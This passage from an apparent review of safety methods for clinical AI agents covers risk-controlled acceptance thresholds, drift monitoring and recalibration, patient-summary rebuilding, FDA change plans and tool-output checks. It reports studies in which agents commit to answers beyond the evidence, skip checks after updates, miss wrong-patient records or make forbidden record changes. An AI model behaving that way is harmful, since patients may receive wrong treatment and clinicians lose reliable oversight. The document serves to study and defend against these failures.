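A simpler system would score and audit only the final answer. Opoku and Banahene show what it would miss by splitting the risk in two:

E[*AR*] = E[*AV*] + E[*A*(1 − *V*)*U*]

E is the average over runs. *A* is 1 if the run proceeds, *V* is 1 if the final answer is visibly wrong, *U* is 1 if an earlier step failed, and *R* is 1 if *V* or *U* is 1. Otherwise each is 0. The term E[*AV*] is the share of runs that proceed with a visibly wrong answer, and E[*A*(1 − *V*)*U*] is the share that proceed with an answer that looks right despite an earlier failure.

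Suppose 600 of 1,000 runs proceed, and 20 of them end in a visibly wrong order while 50 end in an order that looks right but is based on another patient's potassium result. An audit of final answers would put the risk at 2% of all runs, within a 5% limit, although the true risk is 7%. Lowering the threshold would not reliably help, because a score based on the final answer may be just as low for those 50 runs as for sound ones.

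The share of failures that a check of the final answer misses depends on the agent and the task. The ClinTraj audit suggests that in clinical decisions, upstream failures often leave the final answer correct, so checking only the answer is not enough.

### What a 5% limit covers

The limit applies to the share of all runs that both proceed and fail, not to the failure rate among runs that proceed. If 40% of runs proceed, a 5% limit allows up to 12.5% of them to fail (0.05/0.40). The 12.5% matters more to a patient whose treatment goes ahead without review.

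The hospital cannot use the failure rate among accepted runs as the loss in the rule, because the proof requires a loss that never falls as the threshold rises. This rate can fall if the additional runs are mostly sound. A hospital that expected to accept 40% of runs and wanted at most 5% of those to fail could instead set α at 2% (5% of 40%). With 199 calibration runs, that would allow three accepted failures. The stricter threshold would also reduce the share of runs accepted, so the hospital would have to check the failure rate among them again.

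The guarantee is also an average over patients. Suppose 3% of runs proceed and fail among the 90% of patients with healthy kidneys, and 23% do among the 10% with poor kidney function. The overall rate is 5%, which meets the hospital's limit. Separate thresholds for each group would fix this, but each group would need enough calibration runs. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites evidence that letting a model abstain can harm patients with under-represented conditions even when its overall calibration error looks small.

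Chance in the choice of calibration runs also matters. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) studied conformal prediction, a related method that returns a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set includes the right one, in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*. They tested it on microscope images of colon tissue with a target of 90%. With 10 calibration images, the sets included the right answer less than 85% of the time in 19% of calibrations. With 200 images, shortfalls that large disappeared.

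A threshold for agents has the same weakness. If many hospitals each used 199 of their own runs to choose the largest threshold allowed under a 5% limit, their true rates would average about 5%. But roughly one hospital in ten would have a true rate below 3% or above 8% without its staff knowing.

The rule also counts a misspelled note and a dangerous potassium dose as equal failures unless the hospital weights them by harm. Using ClinTraj's harm scale, the hospital could count a mild failure as 1/3, a moderate one as 2/3 and a severe one as 1. The weighted total for 199 runs could then be at most 9, which would permit 9 severe failures or 27 mild ones. Clinicians might not accept that three mild failures are as bad as one severe failure. A separate limit for severe failures avoids this comparison but needs more data. With 199 runs, a 0.5% limit would allow no severe failures among accepted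 runs.

All of this depends on the accuracy of the audit labels. If auditors miss a third of the failed runs, nine recorded failures represent 13 or 14 real ones, and the true risk is about 7% instead of 5%. Errors of this size are plausible, given how little the ClinTraj raters agreed about harm.

### Results and cost in simulation

Opoku and Banahene tested their method in a series of non-clinical experiments with a limit of 8%. In each, they calibrated the rule under stable conditions and then made the task harder, for example with less reliable searches and noisier tools. They compared calibration of the final answer with two versions of whole-run scoring, one with a fixed threshold and one with the full method's adjustment for drift. The table gives the share of runs that proceeded and failed after the change, and how often the system intervened.

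| Experiment | Risk, final answer only | Risk, whole run, fixed | Risk, full method | Interventions, final answer only | Interventions, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tool chain | 10.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 57% | 68% |
| Simulated search and tools | 10.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 75% | 85% |
| Search over public text | 31.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 45% | 69% |
| Question-answering pipeline | 12.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 59% | 58% |
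| Running agent loop | 35.5% | 22.9% | 5.5% | 56% | 86% |

In the simulated tool chain, most of the improvement came from scoring the whole run, which reduced the risk from 10.4% to 1.3%. Adjusting for drift lowered it further, to 0.6%. Over 20 repetitions with different random data, these three risks averaged 11.0%, 2.4% and 1.9%. The intervention rates for both simulations cover the whole test, including the stable period.

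Methods with lower risk usually intervened more often, but in the question-answering pipeline, the full method intervened about as often as final-answer calibration and had less than a tenth of its risk. A better score can therefore reduce risk by identifying bad runs more accurately, without stopping more runs.

The running agent loop is the closest of these tests to a real agent, and its results are the least reassuring. Whole-run scoring with a fixed threshold far exceeded the 8% limit and did worse than a score based on the prompt and search alone (14.5%). The full method met the limit, with 5.5% of all runs proceeding and failing, but only 13.6% of runs proceeded, so about 40% of the accepted runs failed. Opoku and Banahene made this test very hard, with searches failing in 91% of tasks after the change. The result still shows that a system can meet its stated limit while a clinician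 has little reason to trust the runs it accepts.

An intervention can be a new search or a call to a safer tool as well as a clinician's review, so an intervention rate of 68% does not mean that people must read 68% of runs. Retries weaken the guarantee, however, if the agent keeps trying until one attempt scores below the threshold, because each attempt is another chance to accept a failure. The calibration data would then have to treat an attempt and its retries as a single run.

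These experiments used public text and fixed, predictable tools, with no answers from commercial language models. In the simulations, the researchers knew which steps had failed. A hospital would have to rely on imperfect audits and on scores that may miss the failures that matter most. Opoku and Banahene acknowledge that their method would control the wrong quantity if the risk score were poor.

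### Scoring the worst moments of a run

Other researchers give more weight to a run's worst steps. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, reason that one bad episode can ruin a run in which everything else went well. Their software calculates four signals:

- how improbable the model found its own choice of words
- how closely the agent's message repeats an earlier one
- how far a tool's result differs in meaning from the request
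- how far the user's reply differs in meaning from the agent's message.

After weighting the signals, TRACER uses the largest one as the risk of that step. The score for the run is then

(1 − *w*) × average of the riskiest steps + *w* × risk of the single worst step

where *w* is a number between 0 and 1. Unlike ToolChain-CRC's formula, this one does not penalise length. Twenty-seven steps with a risk of 0.02 each give a score of 0.02, not 0.42. The choice between them depends on how runs fail. The product suits tasks in which many small risks add up, and TRACER's formula suits tasks in which failures come from a few obvious breakdowns.

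Tayebati and colleagues tested TRACER on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, using three language models. Its AUROC for predicting failed tasks was 0.67 to 0.81, compared with 0.29 to 0.68 for the models' stated confidence. Using the largest signal beat three other ways of combining the signals in all nine pairings of model and setting, though sometimes by a tiny margin (0.742 against 0.731 in one case).

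With Gemini 2.5 Pro in the shop setting, TRACER flagged 97.3% of failed runs within the first fifth of their steps. In a hospital, such an early warning could let a clinician step in before the agent filed an order. But the paper does not report how many successful runs the same threshold would have flagged. With an AUROC of only 0.67 in that setting, a threshold that catches nearly every failure probably raises many false alarms.

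TRACER ranks runs but does not set an acceptance threshold with a stated error limit. A hospital could add one by using TRACER's score in ToolChain-CRC's rule, which works with any score. TRACER's signals would still miss some clinical errors. For example, if the agent asks for one patient's potassium result and receives another's, the signals could miss the error because the request and result match in meaning, the wording is fluent and nothing repeats.

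### Thresholds in clinical studies

Clinical researchers have mostly applied thresholds to single predictions. *CRC-Router* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to chest X-rays. Five image classifiers estimate the probability of each of 14 findings, such as pneumonia. A small neural network estimates the chance that each prediction is wrong from the average probability and four signs of uncertainty, including disagreement among the classifiers and how unusual the image is. Each finding has its own threshold, with a 5% limit on predictions that are both accepted and wrong.

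Li and colleagues tested the system on a quarter of a public collection of 112,120 X-rays. With a threshold, the share of predictions about infiltration, a hazy shadow in the lung, that were both accepted and wrong fell from 21.9% to 3.5%. Predictions about hernia were wrong only 1.1% of the time without a threshold, so they needed no escalation. Across all findings, the system accepted about 91% of predictions. The researchers also attached it to MedRAX, an agent that interprets chest X-rays, and report that it again balanced risk and acceptance better than the alternatives they tested.

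The 91% figure understates the remaining work. The system must have escalated at least 18.4% of infiltration predictions to remove so many errors. Each image also has 14 predictions, so if each had an independent 9% chance of escalation, 73% of images would need a second look. Escalations probably cluster on the same difficult images, which would lower that figure, but a radiologist would still have to open far more than 9% of images.

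A coverage guarantee can also hold when many of the prediction sets are of little use. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) used electrical signals from the uterus to predict early birth. The prediction sets included the true outcome about 90% of the time, as intended. But 72.7% of them contained both possible outcomes, so a clinician could not use them to tell whether the birth would be early.

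These methods can be difficult to apply to language models. *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026) describes a way to limit false findings when a model extracts facts from medical text, but it needs token probabilities that some leading models do not provide. Other systems use thresholds without a formal guarantee. The system in *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) refers a drug choice to a specialist when different versions of a prompt lead to different prescriptions, and the paper states that it does not claim conformal validity.

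A threshold can also be one condition among several. In *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026), a diagnosis goes to a person if confidence is low, if the recorded symptoms do not support it, or if the language of the note makes an error more likely. Tests in *Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench* (2026) support combining conditions. The tests covered harmful actions by agents, including unsafe dose recommendations in answers to medical questions. Calibrated confidence alone reduced these actions only marginally, but adding runtime checks reduced them to about 10% to 13% of their original number.

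## Detecting drift and deciding when to recalibrate

A hospital chooses its acceptance threshold from past runs, so the threshold becomes less reliable as patients, treatments or software change. Recalibrating the risk score fixes only part of the problem, because an agent may also behave differently after a supplier changes its model or one of its tools, or may rely on a stored summary that no longer describes the patient. The table gives a signal, a trigger and a response for each problem. The triggers are examples, not published standards.

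| What goes out of date | Signal | Example of a trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | Failures are more or less common than the scores predict | The ratio of observed to expected failures passes 1.25, and its confidence interval excludes 1 | Adjust or refit the score, then choose the acceptance threshold again |
| Model or tools | A new version, or different behaviour on fixed test cases | Any version change, or a rise in skipped checks | Restore the old version, or send every run to a clinician until new calibration runs exist |
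| Stored patient summary | The summary conflicts with newer records | A new kidney result, a transfer between wards, or 24 hours since the last rebuild | Discard the summary and rebuild it from source records |

### Calibration drift in clinical risk scores

Much of the research on drift concerns ordinary clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's risk from a fixed set of measurements. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (2021) defines calibration drift as a growing gap between predicted and observed event rates. One example is EuroSCORE, a heart surgery model that soon became outdated because patients' outcomes improved quickly. Changes in measurement can also cause miscalibration, and the paper cites nine real cases.

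Suppose a clinical agent completes 500 runs in a month with an average risk score of 8%. The scores predict 40 failures, but auditors find 60, a rate of 12%. The ratio of observed to expected failures is 1.5, and its approximate 95% confidence interval is

1.5 × exp(±1.96 × √((1 − 0.12)/60)) = 1.18 to 1.90

The interval excludes 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only 100 runs and 12 failures, the ratio would still be 1.5, but the interval would run from 0.88 to 2.55, so the hospital could not rule out chance. With 50,000 runs, the interval around a ratio of 1.05 would exclude 1, but few hospitals would refit a score for so small an error. A useful trigger therefore sets both a minimum error size and a required confidence level.

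Repeated checks also produce false alarms. If a hospital tested a stable score every month, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it would have a 46% chance of at least one in a year (1 − 0.95¹²).

*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* (2022) describes a system that automatically updated models predicting 28-day survival in patients admitted to hospital in New York with COVID-19. The system measured calibration over a window of 2,000 patients, moving forward 500 patients at a time, and updated the model when miscalibration passed a preset limit. The updated models stayed well calibrated through successive waves of the pandemic and always outperformed the originals.

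Overlapping windows react slowly to sudden change. If the failure rate jumped from 8% to 12%, the first 2,000-patient window after the jump would contain 1,500 patients from before it and 500 from after it, giving a rate of 9%. The measured rate would take four steps to reach 12%. A shorter window would respond sooner but give noisier estimates. Because the outcome is measured at 28 days, the system must also wait at least four weeks before it can use a patient's result.

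### The sepsis alerts of early 2020

Hospitals can detect some signs of drift before they know patients' outcomes. Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that warns staff of possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted its alerts around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 three weeks before the first COVID-19 cases to 1,363 three weeks after, even though the number of inpatients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. The share of inpatients with alerts rose from 9% to 21%.

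Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. But the loss of healthier patients cannot explain the whole rise. Even if all 953 patients with alerts had stayed and only patients without alerts had left, the share of patients with alerts would have reached only 14%.

The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, after nurses reported that there were too many. Xu and colleagues cite the 43% rise as an example of a model losing accuracy, but Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. Many of the extra alerts may have been correct. A sudden rise in alerts is a reason to investigate, or to pause a system that overwhelms staff, but a hospital cannot tell from the rise alone whether the scores are too high or too low.

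A hospital can monitor an agent in the same way, without auditing outcomes, by tracking its average risk score, the share of runs it sends to clinicians and its rate of tool errors.

### Adjusting or refitting the score

Once a hospital has evidence of miscalibration, it must decide how much of the model to change. *Learning from drops* (2026), a review of cancer blood tests, recommends basing this on what has gone wrong. If the model still ranks patients well, adjusting the intercept, or the intercept and slope, may be enough. If the relationship between the predictors and the outcome has changed, developers may need to re-estimate the model's coefficients, which requires more data because there are more numbers to estimate.

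If all 500 runs in the example had scored 8%, an intercept adjustment would add this constant to every score's log-odds:

ln(0.12/0.88) − ln(0.08/0.92) = 0.45

A score of 2% would then become 3.1%, and a score of 20% would become 28%. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (2026) used this method on a model that predicts damage to the heart's arteries in Kawasaki disease, a childhood illness. The damage occurred in 2.4% of patients in one Chinese city and 9.7% in another, which made the original scores unreliable in the new setting.

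An intercept adjustment cannot correct scores that are too spread out. In the earlier example of 1,000 runs, where the predicted total was already right, it would achieve nothing. Changing the slope as well gives

new log-odds = −1.22 + 0.39 × old log-odds

This turns 2% into 6% and 18% into 14%, the real failure rates.

*External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* (2022) compared three ways of updating a model for complications after lung surgery in Chinese patients. The first changed only the intercept, which roughly halved the predicted odds. The second also multiplied every coefficient by about 1.34, which spread the scores out more. The third re-estimated each coefficient separately, and open-chest surgery went from raising the predicted risk to lowering it. All three versions had adequate calibration, and re-estimation improved the AUROC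 only from 0.694 to 0.703. The simpler updates look preferable given so small a gain, especially since a reversed coefficient may reflect chance in the local data.

Adjusting the intercept, or both the intercept and the slope, leaves the ranking of runs unchanged as long as the slope is positive. The intercept adjustment would raise the potassium run's score from 0.162 to 0.23, so the run would go to a clinician if the hospital kept its acceptance threshold at 0.20. That may be a sensible precaution, but the hospital still has to count accepted failures among recent runs to find a threshold that meets its limit.

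Hospitals seldom report updating their models. Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, reviewed 56 models in clinical use and found only seven updates (13%), four of which were recalibrations. Developers had assessed calibration during development and internal validation for 32% of the models. Some hospitals may have updated models without publishing this, so 13% could be an underestimate.

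### When successful treatment makes a score look wrong

Recalibration relies on outcomes to show how risky the cases were, but they don't show this reliably when clinicians act on the score. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Clinicians see a high score, give fluids and hydrocortisone, and prevent the fall in pressure. The data then contain a patient with a high score and no event, so the model appears to have overestimated the risk.

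Suppose the model correctly gives 200 patients a score of 30%, so 60 would deteriorate without extra treatment. Clinicians treat all 200 and prevent half of the deteriorations, so only 30 patients deteriorate. Recalibrating the model on these outcomes would lower the scores to 15%. If clinicians treat only patients who score above 20%, the next 200 such patients would receive no extra treatment, and 60 would deteriorate.

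*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022) warns that updates based on such data can remove useful signals from a model. It calls for methods that distinguish drift from the effect of treatment, and for updating methods that remain reliable when clinicians respond to a score.

One approach is to record who received treatment and estimate what would have happened without it. The estimate can be badly wrong if clinicians chose whom to treat for reasons missing from the record, such as how ill someone looked. Another approach is to withhold scores for a small random group of patients, which gives outcomes that the scores did not influence. Withholding scores is hard to justify once there is good evidence that they help.

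Agents allow a more direct solution, because auditors can judge the agent's proposal instead of the patient's outcome. If a physician rejects an agent's dangerous potassium order, the patient comes to no harm, so the order would be labeled a success based on the outcome, even though an auditor who examined the agent's draft would label it a failure. Opoku and Banahene use labels based on the agent's proposal in ToolChain-CRC.

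The hospital must also audit some of the runs that proceeded without review, because labelling only the runs that clinicians saw would reveal nothing about failures among the rest. A random sample would provide this information, with the audited runs weighted to account for those that nobody audited.

### Giving similar past runs more weight

A hospital may need to keep an agent running while conditions change. For this, Opoku and Banahene choose the threshold from past runs that resemble current ones. Their software turns each run into a list of numbers describing the request, the retrieved evidence, the tool calls and the final response. It then measures the distance *dᵢ* between past run *i* and the current run or group of runs, and gives the past run the weight

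*wᵢ* = exp(−*dᵢ*/*h*) / Σₖ exp(−*dₖ*/*h*)

The weights add up to 1, and the constant *h* determines how quickly they fall with distance. A small *h* puts most of the weight on the closest runs, while a very large *h* weights all runs almost equally.

Uneven weights reduce the amount of information in the calibration data. The effective sample size measures this reduction:

*n*_eff = (Σ*wᵢ*)² / Σ*wᵢ*²

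For example, a hospital might have 400 past runs, 40 of them involving patients with poor kidney function. If the current patient also has poor kidney function, each of those 40 runs might receive ten times the weight of each of the other 360. The effective sample size would then be 760²/4,360, or about 132, so the hospital's estimate would be about as uncertain as one from 132 equally weighted runs.

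The method allows for this uncertainty with a margin,

ε = √(ln(*m*/δ) / (2*n*_eff))

where *m* is the number of candidate thresholds and 1 − δ is the confidence level. With 50 candidate thresholds and 95% confidence, 60 effective runs give a margin of 0.24. Reducing the margin to 0.05 takes about 1,400 effective runs.

The hospital must subtract this margin from its limit before choosing a threshold. With a limit of 8%, no threshold can qualify with fewer than 540 effective runs, even if no accepted run failed. With a limit of 5%, the hospital would need about 1,400 effective runs just to bring the margin down to the limit. The basic threshold rule, which assumes no drift, needed only 19.

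### Measuring the distance from past runs

A large effective sample size does not show that the past runs resemble the current one. If every past run were equally unlike it, all the weights would be equal and the effective sample size would be as large as possible. Opoku and Banahene therefore add a term for the remaining distance between past and current runs:

drift margin = *L* × *D* + ε

*D* is the distance between the average features of current runs and the weighted average of past ones. *L* estimates how much the failure rate can change for each unit of distance. To estimate *L* in their test, the researchers compared groups of 60 consecutive runs, calculated how steeply failure rates changed with the features, and used the 90th percentile of these slopes, 0.246.

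On the harder version of the task, the median drift margin was 0.675, compared with a target risk of 0.08. The effective sample size averaged about 705. With 50 thresholds and 95% confidence, that would give a sampling margin of only 0.07, so drift would account for about 0.6 of the 0.675 margin. The formal result would then allow a true risk of up to roughly 0.68, so it gives a hospital no useful assurance.

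The measured risk was much lower, with only 0.3% of runs both proceeding and failing. However, the system intervened in 97.7% of runs, and roughly one in eight of those that proceeded failed. Opoku and Banahene present the margin as a warning that calibration evidence is weak, not as a guarantee of safety. They recommend that operators intervene more often or collect new calibration runs when the margin is large.

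A small margin can also mislead. If the chosen features omit whether a laboratory result belongs to the right patient, a new fault in patient matching may leave *D* unchanged. *D* also compares averages, so opposite changes can cancel out. For example, a ward might receive more very frail and more very fit patients while average frailty stayed the same.

### An alarm for repeated checks

Opoku and Banahene add a running alarm that operators can check after every run without increasing the chance of a false alarm. It keeps a running measure of evidence, *M*, which starts at 1. After *t* runs, its value is

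*M*ₜ = ∏ exp(*η*ₛ(*R*ₛ − α) − *ψ*ₛ)

The product covers runs *s* = 1 to *t*. *Rₛ* is 1 if run *s* proceeded and failed, and 0 otherwise. The risk limit is α, and *ηₛ* controls how much each result changes the evidence. Operators set the correction *ψₛ* before seeing the result. It keeps *M* from growing on average as long as the risk stays within the limit.

The system escalates when *M* reaches 1/δ, which is 20 when δ = 0.05. As long as the true risk stays within the limit, the chance that *M* ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often operators check it.

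For a limit of 8%, operators could tune the alarm to detect a rise to 12%. Each run that proceeded and failed would multiply *M* by 1.5 (12/8), and each other run would multiply it by about 0.957 (88/92). At a true rate of 8%, *M* would stay the same on average. The alarm would typically take about 300 runs to sound at a true rate of 12%, and about 66 at 20%.

The alarm can count a run only after someone has established whether it failed. On a ward with 40 runs a day, 300 runs take about eight days. If audits took another two weeks, the agent would complete 560 more runs before the alarm sounded. About 22 more of those runs would proceed and fail at a 12% rate than at the 8% limit.

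The same difficulty limits the alarm's use within a single run. Opoku and Banahene suggest checking it after each search or tool call, but an auditor will not have labelled the step by then. Software can label some failures immediately, such as a tool error or a mismatched patient identifier. For other steps, operators could use the agent's risk score in place of a label, but the false-alarm guarantee would then depend on the accuracy of a score that may have drifted.

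### Changes in the model and its tools

An agent can become a different system while its risk score stays the same. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published a discussion paper on generative AI in August 2026. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists the parts of a device that can change, according to the paper, including the underlying model, prompts, retrieval method, safety rules and the logic that coordinates its steps.

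Local procedures change too. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* (Ngo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes "skills", documents that tell an agent how to carry out a particular task. Staff must revise these when hospital policies or systems change. If a hospital updates its potassium protocol but leaves the old dose in the agent's instructions, the agent can follow them exactly and still draft the wrong order.

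Xu and colleagues point out that an agent's behaviour can drift in ways that are easy to miss. It may check its work less consistently, or take more or fewer steps to complete the same task. To detect this, a hospital needs a baseline from repeated runs under the same conditions, and most monitoring systems lack one.

A hospital could create 50 invented potassium cases and run the agent ten times on each. If the agent opened the latest kidney result in 490 of the 500 runs before an update and in 450 afterwards, the rate of skipped checks would have risen from 2% to 10%. With only one run per case, the hospital could expect about one skipped check before the update and five after it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Repeating the cases helps, although ten runs of one case provide less information than one run each of ten different cases.

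After a known version change, the hospital should recalibrate without waiting for failures to accumulate, because its old calibration runs came from the previous system. It could restore the earlier version or have a clinician decide every case while it collects new runs. At 40 runs a day, collecting 199 new runs would take five days, plus time for audits. Suppliers may also change a model without notice, so the hospital would need to repeat the test cases regularly and log the model version for every run.

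### Rebuilding the patient's stored summary

Recalibrating the risk score does not correct memory drift, which affects one patient at a time. Errors accumulate when an agent writes each new summary from the previous one. Suppose it rewrites the summary every four hours for four days, and each rewrite has an independent 1% chance of corrupting the entry about kidney function. If the agent never corrects the error, the chance that the entry is wrong after 24 rewrites is 21% (1 − 0.99²⁴). If it instead wrote each summary from the original laboratory results, with the same error rate, the chance that the latest entry was wrong would be 1%.

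In periodic rebuilding, the agent discards its summary, retrieves the source records and writes a new summary, attaching a source and time to each fact. It should also rebuild after events that make the old summary unreliable, such as a new kidney result or a transfer to another ward. For urgent decisions, the agent can retrieve the relevant value again instead of relying on any summary.

Ngo and colleagues explain that retrieval can show users the documents and passages behind an answer, so users can check them, but warn that retrieval can fail. Their review is conceptual, so it supports rebuilding as a design choice but does not establish how many memory errors rebuilding would prevent.

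Rebuilding works poorly if the source records contain the agent's own mistakes. If the agent has wrongly written "normal kidney function" in a progress note, it may later retrieve that note and treat it as independent confirmation. The hospital can reduce this risk by labelling the agent's notes and prioritising laboratory results and records of the drugs nurses actually gave.

A rebuild can also lose information. For example, a nurse may have told the agent that the patient vomited a potassium tablet but not entered this in the record. Before discarding the old summary, the agent should list facts that appear only there and ask a clinician to confirm them. The hospital could also measure memory drift by comparing the old and new summaries. If they often differed on kidney function, medicines or allergies, the hospital could rebuild the summaries more frequently.

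### Planned changes under FDA rules

A manufacturer can describe planned updates to an AI medical device in a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), the agency reviews this plan along with the application to market the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one. The guidance applies to all three of the FDA's main routes to market for devices.

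The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their effects. The earlier edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), calls these parts the description of modifications, the modification protocol and the impact assessment. The modification protocol covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer may propose another approach that complies with the law.

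For the potassium agent, a manufacturer might plan to adjust the risk score's intercept and slope when observed failures exceed predicted failures by a set amount. The protocol would state how many audited runs the adjustment requires and how the manufacturer will test the new score. The impact assessment would cover, among other things, whether the change could increase the number of dangerous orders that proceed without review.

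Few manufacturers have used these plans. Of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, only 43 (5.4%) had an authorised plan, according to a study reported by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. In that study, 72% of the plans contained all four elements checked: a list of changes, a protocol, a plan for notifying users and an impact assessment.

A manufacturer can describe its own recalibration in advance more easily than another company's changes to the underlying model. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper raises the possibility of monitoring both the underlying model and the manufacturer's own for drift. The FDA also asks how the rules should apply when the manufacturer does not control the underlying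 model. The paper sets no requirements, and the FDA is accepting comments until 19 October 2026.

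## Checking what tools return

An agent can be working from another patient's potassium result even when the run has a low risk score, so tool-output validation checks the result itself. Ngo and colleagues explain why such checks belong in the software around the model. A model may not follow an instruction to check its sources, but ordinary code can limit a tool to one patient's record, give it read-only access or reject a faulty result every time.

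### Six checks on one potassium result

The table lists what must hold before the potassium agent uses a result, with an example of how each condition could fail.

| Condition | Example of a fault | What software can settle | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right patient | The result belongs to someone with the same surname | Whether the identifiers match | Whether the blood in the tube came from that patient |
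| Right test and unit | The value is for urine, not blood | Whether the test code and unit are the ones the protocol requires | Whether a related test is an acceptable substitute |
| Final status | The laboratory has released only a preliminary value | Whether the status is final, amended or corrected | Whether an emergency justifies using a preliminary value |
| Recent enough | The 6 a.m. sample predates a potassium drip | The sample's age, and whether the patient has had potassium since | How old a result can be for this patient |
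| Complete | The noon result is on a page the agent never opened | Whether any pages remain | Whether another hospital holds relevant results |
| Known source | Someone typed the number into a progress note | Whether the value came from the laboratory system | Which of two trusted sources to believe if they disagree |

An age limit alone can miss lab results that are out of date. Suppose a hospital accepts potassium results up to eight hours old. At 12:30 p.m., a 6 a.m. result is within the limit, even if the patient has since been given a potassium drip. A second rule could reject any sample taken before the patient's last potassium dose. Software can apply both rules, but clinicians have to write them and identify other events that make a result out of date, such as dialysis.

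A tool's output may also be incomplete because record systems often split long lists of results into pages. If the oldest results come first and the agent reads only one page, the latest value it sees may be days old. Software can request further pages until none remain.

A result can pass all the deterministic checks and still be wrong. If a nurse puts the wrong label on a tube, the identifiers will match even though the blood came from another patient. If red blood cells break open in the tube, the potassium they release can make the reading look normal when the patient's level is low. Software can flag a large change from the previous value, but a clinician must decide whether the patient or the sample explains it.

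Checking each result also does not show whether the agent has gathered enough evidence. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and Xue, 2026) evaluated 16 agentic systems on 750 real patient cases and found that every system committed to an answer more often than the evidence allowed.

### Results and records for the wrong patient

Staff make wrong-patient errors too. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* describes a man who lost a healthy kidney because he shared a name with a patient due for surgery. In another case, a team let a patient in cardiac arrest die because they had opened someone else's record, which contained an order not to resuscitate. Electronic records prevent some of these mistakes and create others. In *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a survey of Swiss physicians, 65 reports concerned selecting or managing the wrong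 patient's record. One physician had clicked on a new patient's name without noticing that the previous patient's record was still open.

*Clinical Agents Don't Care* tested whether agents notice such mismatches. Six models received batches of ten emergency department records from one patient, with instructions to copy the diagnosis codes into the patient's chart. The researchers altered one record in a batch by swapping its header for another patient's, changing one digit of the record number or shifting the age. An agent that was unsure could write "UNKNOWN" or abstain.

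GPT-4.1 flagged the swapped header in 17.4% of runs and never detected the subtler changes. GPT-5-chat never identified a mismatch, although it omitted responses in 12.6% of cases. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may detect more. A hospital does not need to rely on a model for this check, because software that compares two record numbers digit by digit will find any difference.

The comparison works only if the correct identity comes from outside the model. If the agent queries the wrong patient's number, the result will still match the request. The hospital's software should therefore fix the patient when the task begins and reject calls about anyone else. Tasks that properly involve two records, such as a newborn's and the mother's, would need an explicit exception.

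AI scribes, which write notes from consultations, can make errors when they have to infer a patient's identity. *One note in three* (2026), a study of three scribes in use, found about 49 distinct errors in which notes contained invented details of who the patient was. One note described a man who gave his name as John Smith as a 32-year-old woman. Another used the brand name of a chemotherapy drug as the name of a patient whose own name was inaudible. None of the scribes had a patient record to draw on, and a system that filled in these details from the record would not have to guess them.

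### Testing recovery from faulty tools

*MedToolFault and MedGuard* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) deliberately introduces six kinds of fault, including wrong-patient results, into a simulated record system, a technique called fault injection. MedToolFault is the set of tests, and MedGuard is software that sits between an agent and its tools, checks results and tries to recover from faults. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) uses fault injection to test the graders that judge agents.

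| Fault | What the researchers did | How MedGuard responds | Tests per model setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface drift | Made the system reject the usual search term for a patient | Finds the accepted term in the system's published description | 152 |
| Temporary failure | Returned a service error | Retries the read a limited number of times | 255 |
| Stale or incomplete evidence | Returned an old result | Reads the authoritative record and follows every page | 71 |
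| Patient mismatch | Returned other patients' results | Checks the patient reference and reads the right record | 104 |
| Conflicting sources | Returned a preliminary value that conflicted with the record | Checks the source and keeps finalised results | 104 |
| Ambiguous write | Reported that the outcome of a write was unknown | Compares the record before and after | 120 |

The tasks come from MedAgentBench, the record-system benchmark mentioned earlier. Its original scoring checked whether an agent had written the right order but did not execute the order, so it could not detect duplicate orders. Zhan and colleagues added checks of the record itself. After removing repeated tasks, they had 255 test tasks involving 88 groups of patient records. Sixty required the agent to change a record.

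Their main measure is safe success. For each run,

safe success = *A* × *S* × (1 − *U*)

*A* is 1 if the answer is correct, *S* is 1 if the record contains every required change, and *U* is 1 if the agent made any forbidden change. Each is otherwise 0. A run succeeds only if *A* and *S* are 1 and *U* is 0. Forbidden changes include writing to the wrong patient's record, creating duplicates and taking unnecessary actions. If the potassium agent never booked the repeat test but made no forbidden change, *S* and *U* would both be 0 and the run would fail.

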